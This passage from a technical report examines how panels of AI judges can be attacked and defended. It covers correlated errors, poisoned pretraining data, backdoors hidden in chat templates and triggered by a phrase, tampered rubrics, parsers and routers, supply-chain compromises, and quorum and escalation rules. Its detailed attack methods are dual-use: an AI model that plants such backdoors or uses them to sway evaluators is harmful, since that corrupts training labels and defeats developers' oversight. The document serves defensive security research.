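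Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the bound fails for their own three-judge panels. It also fails for the larger panels where they suggest it becomes useful, which have 10 to 30 judges, a correlation of 0.2 and β = 0.2. With that β, the bound is positive only if N_eff exceeds 25, but a correlation of 0.2 limits N_eff to 5. They give N_eff as 3.6 to 7, although their formula gives only 4.4 for 30 judges. At 4.4, the bound guarantees a probability of at least −4.7, which is uninformative because probabilities are never negative.

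A sharper inequality would help only slightly. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits deviations in both directions, although only a shortage of good scores matters here. The one-sided version, Cantelli's inequality, guarantees a probability of at least 1 − 1/(1 + β² × N_eff), which is always positive. At the measured correlations, with two of seven judges compromised, this guaranteed minimum is below 10%.

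The error limit still holds when judges' errors are correlated, because it depends only on how many judges are close to the truth. A developer can count how often enough judges are close on items with trusted scores, rather than relying on a formula, but the count applies only to similar items.

### Rules that model the correlation

Some rules try to discount agreement between judges that usually make the same mistakes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from physics in which each pair of judges has a coupling, a number for how strongly the two tend to vote alike. If x_j is 1 when judge j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise, the panel chooses "yes" when

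b + (sum of a_j × x_j) + (sum over pairs of b_jk × x_j × x_k) ≥ 0

The first two terms form an ordinary weighted vote. The last term adjusts for pairs that vote "yes" together. If the couplings are the same whichever label is true, the pair terms cancel, and the rule becomes a weighted vote whose weights and threshold account for the correlation.

In one of their examples, judges 1 and 3 usually agree and judge 2 usually differs from them. When judge 1 votes "no" and the other two vote "yes", multiplying the judges' separate probabilities gives "yes" a probability of 97%. But this combination of votes is 25 times as common when the truth is "no", so the correct probability of "yes" is 3.8%. Such a reversal is rare here, since this combination occurs on only about 0.25% of items.

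Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the model without any correct labels, using the same kind of alternating estimation as Dawid–Skene. The table gives the accuracy for six judges on three tasks.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted majority | Same couplings for both labels | Separate couplings for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
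| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Correctness of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These large gains qualify Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can get more from correlated judges. The effective number of votes measures the variance of an average, so it does not limit a rule that uses the pattern of votes. However, the best results used 1,000 to 3,000 items, and a panel of seven would require 56 parameters besides the overall frequency of each label.

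CARE, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, looks for influences that affect many judges at once, such as a liking for long answers. For numerical scores it works as follows:

1. Calculate the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, which describes how each pair's scores are related once the other judges' scores are known.
2. Split this matrix into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many of them.
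3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as true quality and the others as biases.
4. Score each item by the quality factor.

CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets. Its largest reduction relative to a majority vote was 26.8%, but on that dataset plain averaging also did much better than voting, and CARE's error was only 9% below the average's. On yes/no and preference tasks, the better of CARE's two versions beat the other methods on five of six datasets, but choosing the wrong version could give worse results than a plain majority vote. When tested on the six kinds of worthless answers, the version for labels accepted none of two kinds and between 37% and 50% of the other four.

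Step 3 is the most vulnerable to attack. If manipulative text sways most of the judges, their shared reaction to it may be the strongest factor, and CARE would then mistake that reaction for quality. When it is doubtful that the strongest factor reflects quality, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the right one. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave adversarial judges to earlier studies that had correct labels to learn from.

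A rule that gives independent judges more weight can favour compromised ones. Suppose the five honest judges' errors correlate at 0.4. The attacker gives its two judges random errors on ordinary items, so that all seven are 80% accurate there but the two compromised ones appear independent. The correlation-based weighting that Kohli tested would give each compromised judge a weight of 1 and each honest judge 0.385. The two compromised judges would then outweigh the five honest ones, by 2 to 1.92, and decide every item that contains the trigger. A plain majority would still be right on 76.2% of those items under the shared draw.

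Hossain and colleagues tested two other rules that account for shared errors, using them to choose which labels to keep. One improved the accuracy of the kept labels by 2 to 5 points when a known group of judges failed together, but neither beat a plain majority vote on any of eight fact-checking datasets. They recommend comparing rules on about 100 trusted examples before use. A developer who expects an attack should also cap the weights a rule learns.

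## Shared suppliers: one compromise that reaches several judges

Honest judges make some of the same mistakes by accident. An attacker can also make several judges fail together by compromising something they all depend on. A single tampered file may then corrupt several votes, so measuring the panel's tolerance by the number of compromised judges can make it look safer than it is.

### What judges can share

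| Component | What it does | Judges that one compromise can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The pretrained network that a developer adapts into a judge | Every judge adapted from it |
| Training data | Text or labelled examples from which a model learns | Every judge trained on it |
| Teacher model | Writes examples for training other models | Every judge trained on its examples |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights that specialises a base model | Every judge that loads it |
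| Chat template | A short program that arranges instructions and text in the format a model expects | Every judge that runs the tampered copy |
| Rubric | Sets out what to assess and how | Every judge that reads it |
| Parser | Extracts the verdict from a judge's reply | Every judge whose replies it reads |
| Hosting service | Runs the models or relays requests to them | Every judge behind it |

Product names do not reveal these connections. Two companies may sell judges under different names that both started from the same open-weight model.

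### Counting components instead of judges

To find how many compromised components a panel can tolerate, the designer lists the judges that depend on each component, then looks for the smallest set of components that, if compromised, would affect more judges than the aggregation rule can tolerate. The answer is one less than the size of that set.

Suppose our seven judges use four base models. Three judges run on model A, two on model B, and one each on models C and D. If honest judges were always right, majority vote would still give the correct verdict with three corrupted votes. The panel could therefore tolerate the compromise of any one base model, but not of every pair, because A and any other model together give the attacker at least four votes. If all seven verdicts pass through one parser, the panel can't tolerate even one compromised component, because whoever controls the parser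 writes all seven votes.

If honest judges are right 80% of the time, the panel can tolerate only one compromised judge at the 90% standard in our specification, so compromising either A or B is enough to make it fail.

A developer could give each base model one vote, decided by a majority of the judges that use it. The table shows the panel's accuracy on targeted items under each arrangement, assuming that honest errors are independent and a coin flip settles ties.

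| Compromised base model | One vote per judge | One vote per base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 91.9% |
| A (three judges) | 41.0% | 70.4% |
| B (two judges) | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| C or D (one judge) | 90.1% | 75.0% |

Regrouping the votes helps a great deal against a compromise of A, but the panel then scores almost five points lower when there is no attack and is weaker against a compromise of C or D. Replacing some of the judges that use A and B with judges built on other models would be better, if the developer can find good ones.

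### Small shared risks outweigh larger separate ones

Suppose each of the seven judges has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The probability that the attacker gets at least four is the sum of

C(7, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(7 − k)

over k from 4 to 7, which is about 0.02%. If the judges also share a parser with a 1% chance of being compromised, the parser is some fifty times likelier to hand over the panel, although it is five times safer than any one judge.

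With these illustrative percentages, effort is probably better spent on securing the parser than the individual judges. Halving every judge's risk to 2.5% would cut the 0.02% to about 0.001%, but the total risk of losing the panel would stay at about 1%. Halving the parser's risk would nearly halve the total.

Sharing base models makes it more likely that an attacker captures a majority of judges, but less likely that any judge is compromised. If each of the four base models in our example has an independent 5% risk, the attacker captures at least four of the seven judges 0.7% of the time, about 37 times as often as when all seven risks are independent. But the chance that at least one judge is compromised falls from 30.2% to 18.5%, because there are fewer suppliers to attack. Fewer suppliers would therefore be safer for a panel that could not withstand even one bad judge, but concentration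 removes most of the benefit of having seven judges when the panel relies on outvoting bad ones.

### Poisoned data and inherited backdoors

Experiments on judges cover only some of the shared components. BadJudge showed that poisoned fine-tuning data can corrupt a judge, and experiments on judges also provide direct evidence on rubrics. The evidence on pretraining data, chat templates, parsers and hosting services comes from other models, so applying it to judges is an inference.

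A panel's exposure to poisoned pretraining data depends partly on whether the sheer volume of text used to train large models protects them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger preceded random text, to train the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

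The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

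An attacker may not need more poisoned documents to compromise larger judges. If several companies collect text from the same websites, the same few hundred documents could reach all their models, including judges with different base models. Souly and colleagues did not test this on separately developed commercial models, whose makers may filter out such documents. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened one of the backdoors they tried. A backdoor that makes a judge produce gibberish would also be more likely to stall the pipeline than to flip a label.

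Developers usually fine-tune the base models they download, but this does not always remove a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are models that use tools and browse websites. They fine-tuned a backdoored model on clean data and found that the attack remained effective. In another experiment, they hid instructions in the web pages and tool outputs that a teacher model read while producing training examples. The teacher followed the instructions, and models trained on its examples learned the backdoor without the attacker directly altering the dataset.

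In the study's tests, a small number of poisoned examples could make an agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. Four models designed to screen for harmful behaviour and one method that inspects weights all failed to stop the attack. If judges inherit backdoors in the same way, a backdoor in a base model or teacher could spread to every judge derived from it, even when different companies did the fine-tuning.

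### Backdoors in chat templates

An attacker can also add a backdoor to a downloaded model without changing its weights. Many open-weight models circulate as GGUF files, which bundle the weights with a chat template that runs every time someone uses the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to such templates. The new lines checked the user's latest message for a trigger phrase and, if it was there, inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the developer's own.

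In one test, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Across 18 models from seven families, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Unless both the tampered template and the trigger were present, accuracy stayed within about two points of its normal level on average. The attack also worked on all four programs the researchers used to run the models, so using different software for each judge would not help.

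These models weren't acting as judges, but a judge's prompt seems well suited to the attack. The software pastes the item being judged into the user's message, so anyone who can write the item can include the trigger. The hidden instruction could then be to approve the item.

One compromise is more likely to reach both downloaded judges on our panel through the person who packaged them than through a shared template. Model makers typically publish full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them into the smaller files that people download. If the same volunteer converted both judges, that person could tamper with both. Templates are widely shared too. In April 2026, the model repository Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files containing only 3,130 distinct templates. But each file carries its own copy, so tampering with one does not alter the others.

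Fogel and colleagues found that the repository's automated security scans passed the tampered files. A developer can easily detect tampering by comparing each template with the one the model's maker published, or remove a template backdoor completely by substituting a trusted copy. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because weights are harder to read than a template.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

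Checking the text that a teacher model writes may not reveal everything it passes on. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
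2. Have it continue thousands of number sequences, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student, which starts from the same base model, on the remaining sequences.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual way of training adapters. Feng and colleagues found that updating all the student's weights also transferred the preference, but required far more data. With 25,800 sequences, the student answered "cat" 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest possible adapter, and 3% of the time when they updated all its weights. Turning a base model into a judge with an adapter takes little compute, so the more susceptible case is also a practical one.

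Subliminal learning through numbers works best when the teacher and student share a base model, and is weak otherwise. In our example, a teacher built on model A could therefore influence the three judges that use A, but probably not the other four. The designer has already grouped those three judges, so this transfer adds another way to compromise the group without making the group much larger.

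The condition is less strict for ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), teachers with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, passed it on to students from other model families through answers to everyday instructions, even after filters removed explicit references. Feng and colleagues think subtle traces of the preference in the wording explain this. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that transfer between different models becomes possible when the questions cover a wide range of subjects.

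*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for one part of a judging pipeline. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge instructed to love a particular animal then picked the sequences that this instruction had made relatively most and least likely, and the researchers trained the student on these choices with DPO. The judge wrote none of the training text, so it could influence the student only through its choices.

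The labels increased the student's preference for cats by 5.47 on the study's scale, compared with a control. For a student trained on a biased teacher's text, the increase was 6.52, so the labels alone were nearly as effective. For lions, the labels had a larger effect than the text (9.51 against 1.40), while the effect for pandas was weaker. The judge and student were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the main experiment calculated preferences from the judge's internal probabilities instead of asking for a written verdict, which makes the signal cleaner than in most panels.

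This experiment shows that a judge can influence a model that learns from its labels. It does not show that one teacher can corrupt several judges, and the trait transferred was a simple preference, not a trigger. Still, it gives developers some reason to avoid judges that share a base model with the model they are training, particularly if those judges could form a majority.

### Rubrics, parsers and routers

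Every judge on the panel uses the same rubric, and an attacker can tamper with it without access to any model. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this on real judges in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*. They had a language model repeatedly revise a rubric using examples of the judge's supposed errors. The examples from a benchmark were real errors, but those from the type of item the attacker wanted to affect were correct verdicts that the researchers had marked as wrong. The model revised the rubric to improve it and was not told about the false markings.

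Ding and colleagues accepted only revised rubrics that did at least as well as the original on held-out benchmark items. These rubrics still reduced judges' accuracy on the targeted items by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and up to 27.9% for harmlessness. Models trained on the resulting labels also showed the bias. Combining several judges weakened the effect but did not remove it, as expected when every judge reads the same misleading instructions. A developer should therefore restrict who can edit the rubric and test every revision on trusted examples of the items the panel will label.

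The nearest evidence for parsers comes from Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. They changed what users saw from 15 models by tampering with the scripts and configuration files that process model output, without modifying the models themselves. They did not test judges, but a panel's parser is the same kind of script.

Routers create a similar problem. A router is a service that offers one interface to models from several companies, and many developers use one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router handles the decrypted messages and can rewrite them, either every time or only when a trigger appears. Drawing seven judges from seven companies therefore does not protect a panel if all their replies pass through one malicious router. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites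 research that found malicious routers already in operation.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router in protected hardware that can prove it forwards messages unchanged. This blocked all four attacks in the paper's tests. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that model providers sign their responses so that the recipient can detect any alteration. Until providers sign their responses, calling each one directly removes the router as a shared component.

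### The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that it has more than 95 million downloads a month. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026.

On March 24, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that stayed online for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used when building its software. The malicious code searched for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK estimates the attack affected 2,500 organisations, though CloudSEK cautions that it inferred this figure from likely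 exposure.

The second attack came on October 21. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the malicious version was available for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. The attackers were trying stolen credentials within hours. By October 26, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Neither attack is known to have changed a judge's verdict. *Rewriting the Response Path* points out that the March incident involved malicious code in the package, not tampering with models' replies. But if a panel had used the package to call all its judges, the attackers' code would have run in the same environment that handled their verdicts and could have altered them.

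The two incidents also show the limits of common precautions. In March, users of the project's official Docker image were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies. LiteLLM says that in October its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version, so a valid signature would not have exposed it. Delaying upgrades would have helped both times, since each malicious version was available for only hours.

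A compromised component can also affect more judges than it was installed to serve. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, a package for calling one company's models. A panel might use the package for only one judge, but if it ran on the same machine as the aggregator, the malicious code might reach every verdict. Running each judge's software separately, with its own credentials and no access to the other judges' results, limits such a compromise to one vote.

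### Voting among models trained on separate data

Shared training data makes several models vulnerable to the same poison, and one defence does the reverse by ensuring that no two models share any. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use this idea to give a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction. The method works as follows:

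1. Assign each training example to one of k groups by a fixed calculation on the example itself, called a hash.
2. Train one classifier on each group, using a procedure that always gives the same result for the same data.
3. Let the k classifiers vote on each new item, and return the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing one example changes only one group, so it changes at most one classifier and one vote. The hash depends only on the example, so the change does not move other examples between groups. Suppose the winning label has a votes and the runner-up has b. In the worst case, each of r poisoned examples moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner still wins if a − r > b + r, which is the same as

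r < (a − b) / 2

If 700 classifiers vote "safe" and 300 vote "unsafe", no set of 199 added or removed examples can change the result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, one removal and one addition. The proof holds whatever the poison contains. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the protection extends to backdoors with triggers that would not work without poisoned training data.

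Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against more than 500 added training examples. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, they could certify at least half against only nine. Certifying 500 additions requires a lead of more than 1,000 votes, so it takes more than 1,000 classifiers. Splitting MNIST's 60,000 training images among that many gives each classifier fewer than 60. That is enough to learn simple digits, but most tasks need more examples.

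Later work improves the guarantee but keeps this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, both this method and the earlier one come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when they use the most data-efficient learner.

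Large pretrained judges do not fit the method well. Their developers train them on overlapping collections of public text and rarely disclose the contents, so a panel's designer cannot show that any two judges were trained on separate data. Pretraining seven new models, each on a different seventh of the text, would be very expensive and would probably make each one worse. Training at that scale is also hard to repeat exactly.

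Even if a developer did all this, a panel of seven judges could certify a label against at most three poisoned documents. That requires a unanimous verdict, which gives a lead of seven votes. A 4–3 verdict certifies nothing. The real protection might be much greater, because the proof assumes that one bad document can corrupt a model, whereas Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded with 250 documents and failed with 100. If each judge took 250 documents to corrupt, capturing four judges with separate data would take 1,000. But this estimate extrapolates from one kind of attack and isn't guaranteed.

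A developer can more easily separate the data used for fine-tuning. Levine and Feizi's version for attackers who can change only labels trains each classifier on all the unlabelled data but only one group's labels. Judges that start from one clean base model and learn from separate sets of labels are in a similar position. The certificate then covers the labels but not the base model, and a backdoor there would still reach every judge.

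The proof also works for units larger than a single example, as long as each unit affects only one judge. If seven companies supply the labels, the developer can train each judge only on the labels from a different company. A unanimous verdict is then safe against any three dishonest companies, however many labels each supplied.

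## Abstaining and escalating when judges disagree

A 4–3 verdict is much easier to overturn than a 7–0 verdict, but a majority rule treats them alike. The aggregator can instead require a quorum of matching votes and withhold the label from any item that falls short. The developer can then discard the unresolved item or escalate it to a stronger check. A higher quorum lets fewer wrong labels through but leaves more items unresolved.

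### What each quorum costs

Suppose f of n judges vote for the wrong label on every item the attacker targets, and the quorum is q. The panel accepts the right label only if at least q of the n − f honest judges choose it, and accepts the wrong label if at least q − f of them err. The table gives the results for our seven judges with independent errors.

| Quorum | Targeted items, two compromised judges: right / wrong / unresolved | Clean panel: right / wrong / unresolved |
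|---|---|---|
| 4 (majority) | 73.7% / 26.3% / 0% | 96.7% / 3.3% / 0% |
| 5 | 32.8% / 5.8% / 61.4% | 85.2% / 0.5% / 14.3% |
| 6 | 0% / 0.7% / 99.3% | 57.7% / 0.04% / 42.3% |
| 7 | 0% / 0.03% / 99.97% | 21.0% / 0.001% / 79.0% |

The highest quorum at which honest judges can still settle an item by themselves is n − f, or five here. With a quorum of six, the panel accepts few labels on targeted items, and all of them are wrong because the five honest judges cannot supply six votes for the correct label. The panel then does no useful labelling on those items and leaves the work to the next check.

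Our specification requires the right label on 90% of targeted items. If the stronger check is right on a share r of the items it receives, a quorum of five gives

32.8% + 61.4% × r

so r must be at least 93.2%. On ordinary items, a check that is right 68.4% of the time would be enough to reach the required 95%. The developer cannot tell which items are targeted, so the check has to be good enough for the harder case.

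### What the attacker gains instead

Sometimes an attacker wants items to be discarded. Suppose the targeted items are comparisons that would train a model to rank one company's product below a rival's, and the developer discards any item that misses the quorum. Out of 1,000 such items, a majority vote produces 737 right labels and 263 wrong ones, a surplus of 474 right labels. A quorum of five produces 328 right and 58 wrong, a surplus of 270. The remaining labels are more accurate, but they push the model less strongly toward the correct ranking. A quorum of six leaves about seven labels, all of them wrong.

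The attacker can also overload the reviewers. If it doesn't know the right labels, it can have both compromised judges vote against its best guess on every item. If that guess is right 80% of the time, a quorum of five leaves about half of all items unresolved, 3.5 times the normal load. If reviewers can handle only 15% of items and the software uses the majority label for the other unresolved items, the error rate on targeted items rises from 5.8% to about 20%, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. The attack exposes the two judges, because they would be right on only 20% of items.

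Someone who writes the items being judged can attack the escalation decision without controlling a judge. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, studied cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and a decision module chooses whether to pass the question to a stronger one. By changing only the input text, they could force needless escalation, which raised token costs by up to 148.9%, or suppress escalation, which cut accuracy by up to 84.6%. Filters helped only partly. At its strictest setting, one filter stopped about 80% of the attacks but also rejected 45.5% of harmless inputs.

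Routers, which choose a model before any model has answered, have the same weakness. *RerouteGuard* (2026) reports an attack that raised the share of mathematics questions going to the stronger model from 50% to 70.2%.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that assigned images to a classifier or one of several simulated experts. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2% when the attack disrupted the assignments, and to 13.4% when it steered images to the weakest expert. A more robust version was 49.8% and 64.8% accurate under the same attacks, but only 67.0% accurate on clean images.

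In all of these systems, a trained model reads the input and decides where to send it. A quorum is safer in this respect because ordinary code counts the votes, so manipulative text can affect the decision only by swaying the judges.

### What to do with a contested item

| Option | Bias it introduces | Opening for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | Removes hard and subjective items | Get chosen items dropped |
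| Ask a stronger judge | One model's preferences settle every close call | Split the panel, then mislead one judge |
| Check the facts | Favours claims that a source can confirm | Plant false sources |
| Ask a person | Reviewers bring their own tastes and get tired | Send more items than they can read |

Discarding items without a quorum changes the training data even when nobody attacks. Suppose, as before, that two thirds of the items are easy, and that honest judges are right 90% of the time on easy items and 60% on hard ones. A quorum of five then removes 2.6% of the easy items and 48.4% of the hard ones, so the hard items' share of the data falls from a third to about a fifth. A model trained on the remaining data gets less practice on hard items, which is probably the practice it needs most.

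Escalating to a stronger judge keeps those items, but that judge has the weakness of any single judge, and an attacker can decide which items reach it. If the stronger judge were right on 90% of the contested items, our panel would be right on 88.1% of targeted items, slightly below the standard. The stronger judge should see only the item and the rubric, not the panel's arguments.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge decides whether an answer is correct and searches the web for evidence only if it is unsure. If it is still unsure after searching, it abstains and flags the item for human review. On a set of trivia questions with a target error rate of 20%, one judge accepted about 45% of its verdicts without searching. The method suits factual questions but can't settle which of two answers has the better tone. Anyone who can get a page into the search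 results can also supply false evidence.

Human labels are expensive, so it matters which items get them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on labels from GPT-4o, looked for comparisons where the model disagreed with those labels, and had people relabel a selection of them. With human labels on 6% of a dialogue dataset, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, close to the result with human labels on the whole dataset. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen items helped only slightly.

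However, the method depends on wrong labels conflicting with the pattern in the rest of the data. If an attacker mislabels every item containing a trigger in the same way, the reward model may learn that pattern and fail to flag the labels.

### Whether a statistical guarantee survives an attacker

A judge's confidence can also decide when to escalate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, proved a limit on how many errors such a system lets through. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. Calibration then works as follows:

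1. Collect a few hundred comparisons with human labels. Most of the experiments used 500.
2. Set a very high confidence threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons above it.
3. From that count, calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before that rate exceeds the limit.

Step 3 adds a safety margin. If 200 comparisons lie above the threshold, the judge can disagree with people on at most 14 of them (7%) for the method to guarantee a disagreement rate of at most 10%. Without this margin, thresholds that met the target on the calibration data often missed it on new items.

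Judges tend to overstate their confidence, so Jung and colleagues prompted each judge several times, with example verdicts from a different simulated annotator each time, and averaged the results. They also built a cascade in which Mistral-7B judged first, GPT-3.5 took the items on which Mistral was not confident enough, and GPT-4 took what was left. On summaries, with a target of 90%, the cascade gave verdicts on 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Using GPT-4 alone and trusting its stated confidence met the target in 42.0% of splits.

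People also found the abstained items harder. On a set of chatbot comparisons, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority label when the cascade abstained, compared with 90.2% when it gave a verdict. A single reviewer who matched the majority only 81.5% of the time would fall well short of the 93.2% our panel needs. Items that judges disagree on only because of an attack may be easier for people than these.

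The proof assumes that the calibration items and the later items are independent draws from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this by calibrating on some models' answers and testing on other models' answers. The cascade still met every target in more than 90% of runs, although with a target of 85% it gave verdicts on 55.4% of items instead of 63.2%. This shows some resistance to ordinary change, but the experiment did not test deliberate attempts to defeat the threshold.

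An attacker could use a trigger to get wrong labels accepted despite the cascade's guarantee. The calibration set may contain no items with the trigger, and even if it does, the guarantee covers only the average over accepted items. Suppose 2% of items carry a trigger and the cascade accepts the wrong label on all of them. At the coverage achieved on summaries, they would make up only about 3.5% of accepted labels, which fits within a 10% error limit.

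The first judge in the cascade can also end the process alone, so an attacker who controls it can report high confidence in a wrong label and keep the item from reaching any other judge. Attacks on the text can weaken the confidence threshold too, since earlier research cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' confidence becomes less reliable under jailbreak attacks.

Later methods make the same basic assumption. *SCOPE* (2026) bounds the error among accepted comparisons and reduces order bias in the judge's confidence. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) argues that single judges are too poorly calibrated for this purpose and uses several. A developer could likewise calibrate a quorum, with the advantage that no single judge controls the vote count.

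### When the whole panel agrees on something false

Disagreement gives no warning when judges make the same mistake or react to the same trigger. Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong on 5.1% of items, and no quorum would have caught those errors. The next table shows how often our panel accepts a wrong label on targeted items when two judges are compromised, under the two earlier models of correlated errors, each with a correlation of 0.4.

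| Quorum | Independent errors | Shared draw on 40% of items | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.3% | 23.8% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 8.0% | 3.9% |

If the judges' errors are independent, raising the quorum from four to five removes more than three quarters of the wrong labels. Under the varying-difficulty model, which fitted Kohli's data better, it removes fewer than two fifths.

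*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured this problem on factual claims. The researchers made true statements false by changing a number or a name in each. They then asked three small judges from different companies whether each claim was true, without giving them any reference. They looked first at false claims that GPT-4o could detect, to exclude impossible cases. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with altered numbers and 3.1% of those with altered names, respectively 3 and 18 times the rates that independent errors would have produced.

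Zhou and Lin then compared ways of using trusted references, with these results over all the false claims in held-out data:

| Policy | False claims accepted (numbers / names) | True claims accepted (numbers / names) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no references | 42.7% / 11.9% | 58.1% / 63.9% |
| References only when judges disagree | 20.1% / 3.5% | 76.2% / 84.1% |
| References for every claim the majority accepts | 0% / 0% | 58.1% / 63.9% |
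| References for every claim | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

The 20.1% and 3.5% are claims that all three judges got wrong, so no disagreement triggered a check. Checking every accepted claim caught these errors and took 50% to 62% fewer judge calls than giving references for every claim. But many true claims stayed rejected, because this policy never rechecks rejected claims.

JuryProbe is a test for whether to turn this policy on. It flags a panel if the judges' mistakes on labelled false claims are clearly correlated and unanimous mistakes are much more common than expected by chance. Zhou and Lin point out that once it flags a panel, the improvement comes entirely from checking the accepted claims. The test gives no formal guarantee, and Zhou and Lin did not show that any panel was safe to leave unchecked on natural data.

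References do not always help. On self-contradictory claims, a majority vote of judges without references accepted 1.3% of the false ones, while the same judges accepted 13.8% when they had references for every claim. On scientific claims, a deliberately weak search tool reduced the share of false claims accepted from 21.1% to about 2%, but it also reduced the share of true claims accepted from 59.5% to about 30%.

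None of the judges in these tests was compromised, and the same judges voted before and after seeing the references. A judge with a trigger could vote wrongly both times. References can still make the honest judges more accurate, and they may be the easiest way to raise our five judges' accuracy from 80% to the 89% that a majority vote needs.

When there is no budget to check every accepted item, a risk score can help choose which ones to check. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* proposes a score that doesn't require correct labels. It rises when the panel's overall preference is unclear, when a judge's confidence doesn't match what the other judges' responses predict, and when verdicts change with the order of answers or the wording of the rubric. On a set of chatbot comparisons, the majority was wrong on 34.3% of all items and on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. When four simpler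 scores were used to select the low-risk half, the error rate was between 22.2% and 25.2%. The low-risk half still contains many errors, and items with a trigger that produces confident, stable votes from several judges would get low risk scores.

### Letting a minority reject an item

If all the judges on a panel tend to approve too much, the panel can give extra weight to the few that object. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A minority veto, which rejected an item if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

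Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. Across six models, the largest error in that estimate was 4.8% with majority vote and 2.8% with the veto. Before the researchers repaired unreadable verdicts, the largest error with majority vote was 14.8%, while the veto was largely unaffected because it counts only explicit objections. They needed human labels to find that four objections was the best threshold for the veto, and that threshold still let through more than two thirds of the invalid feedback.

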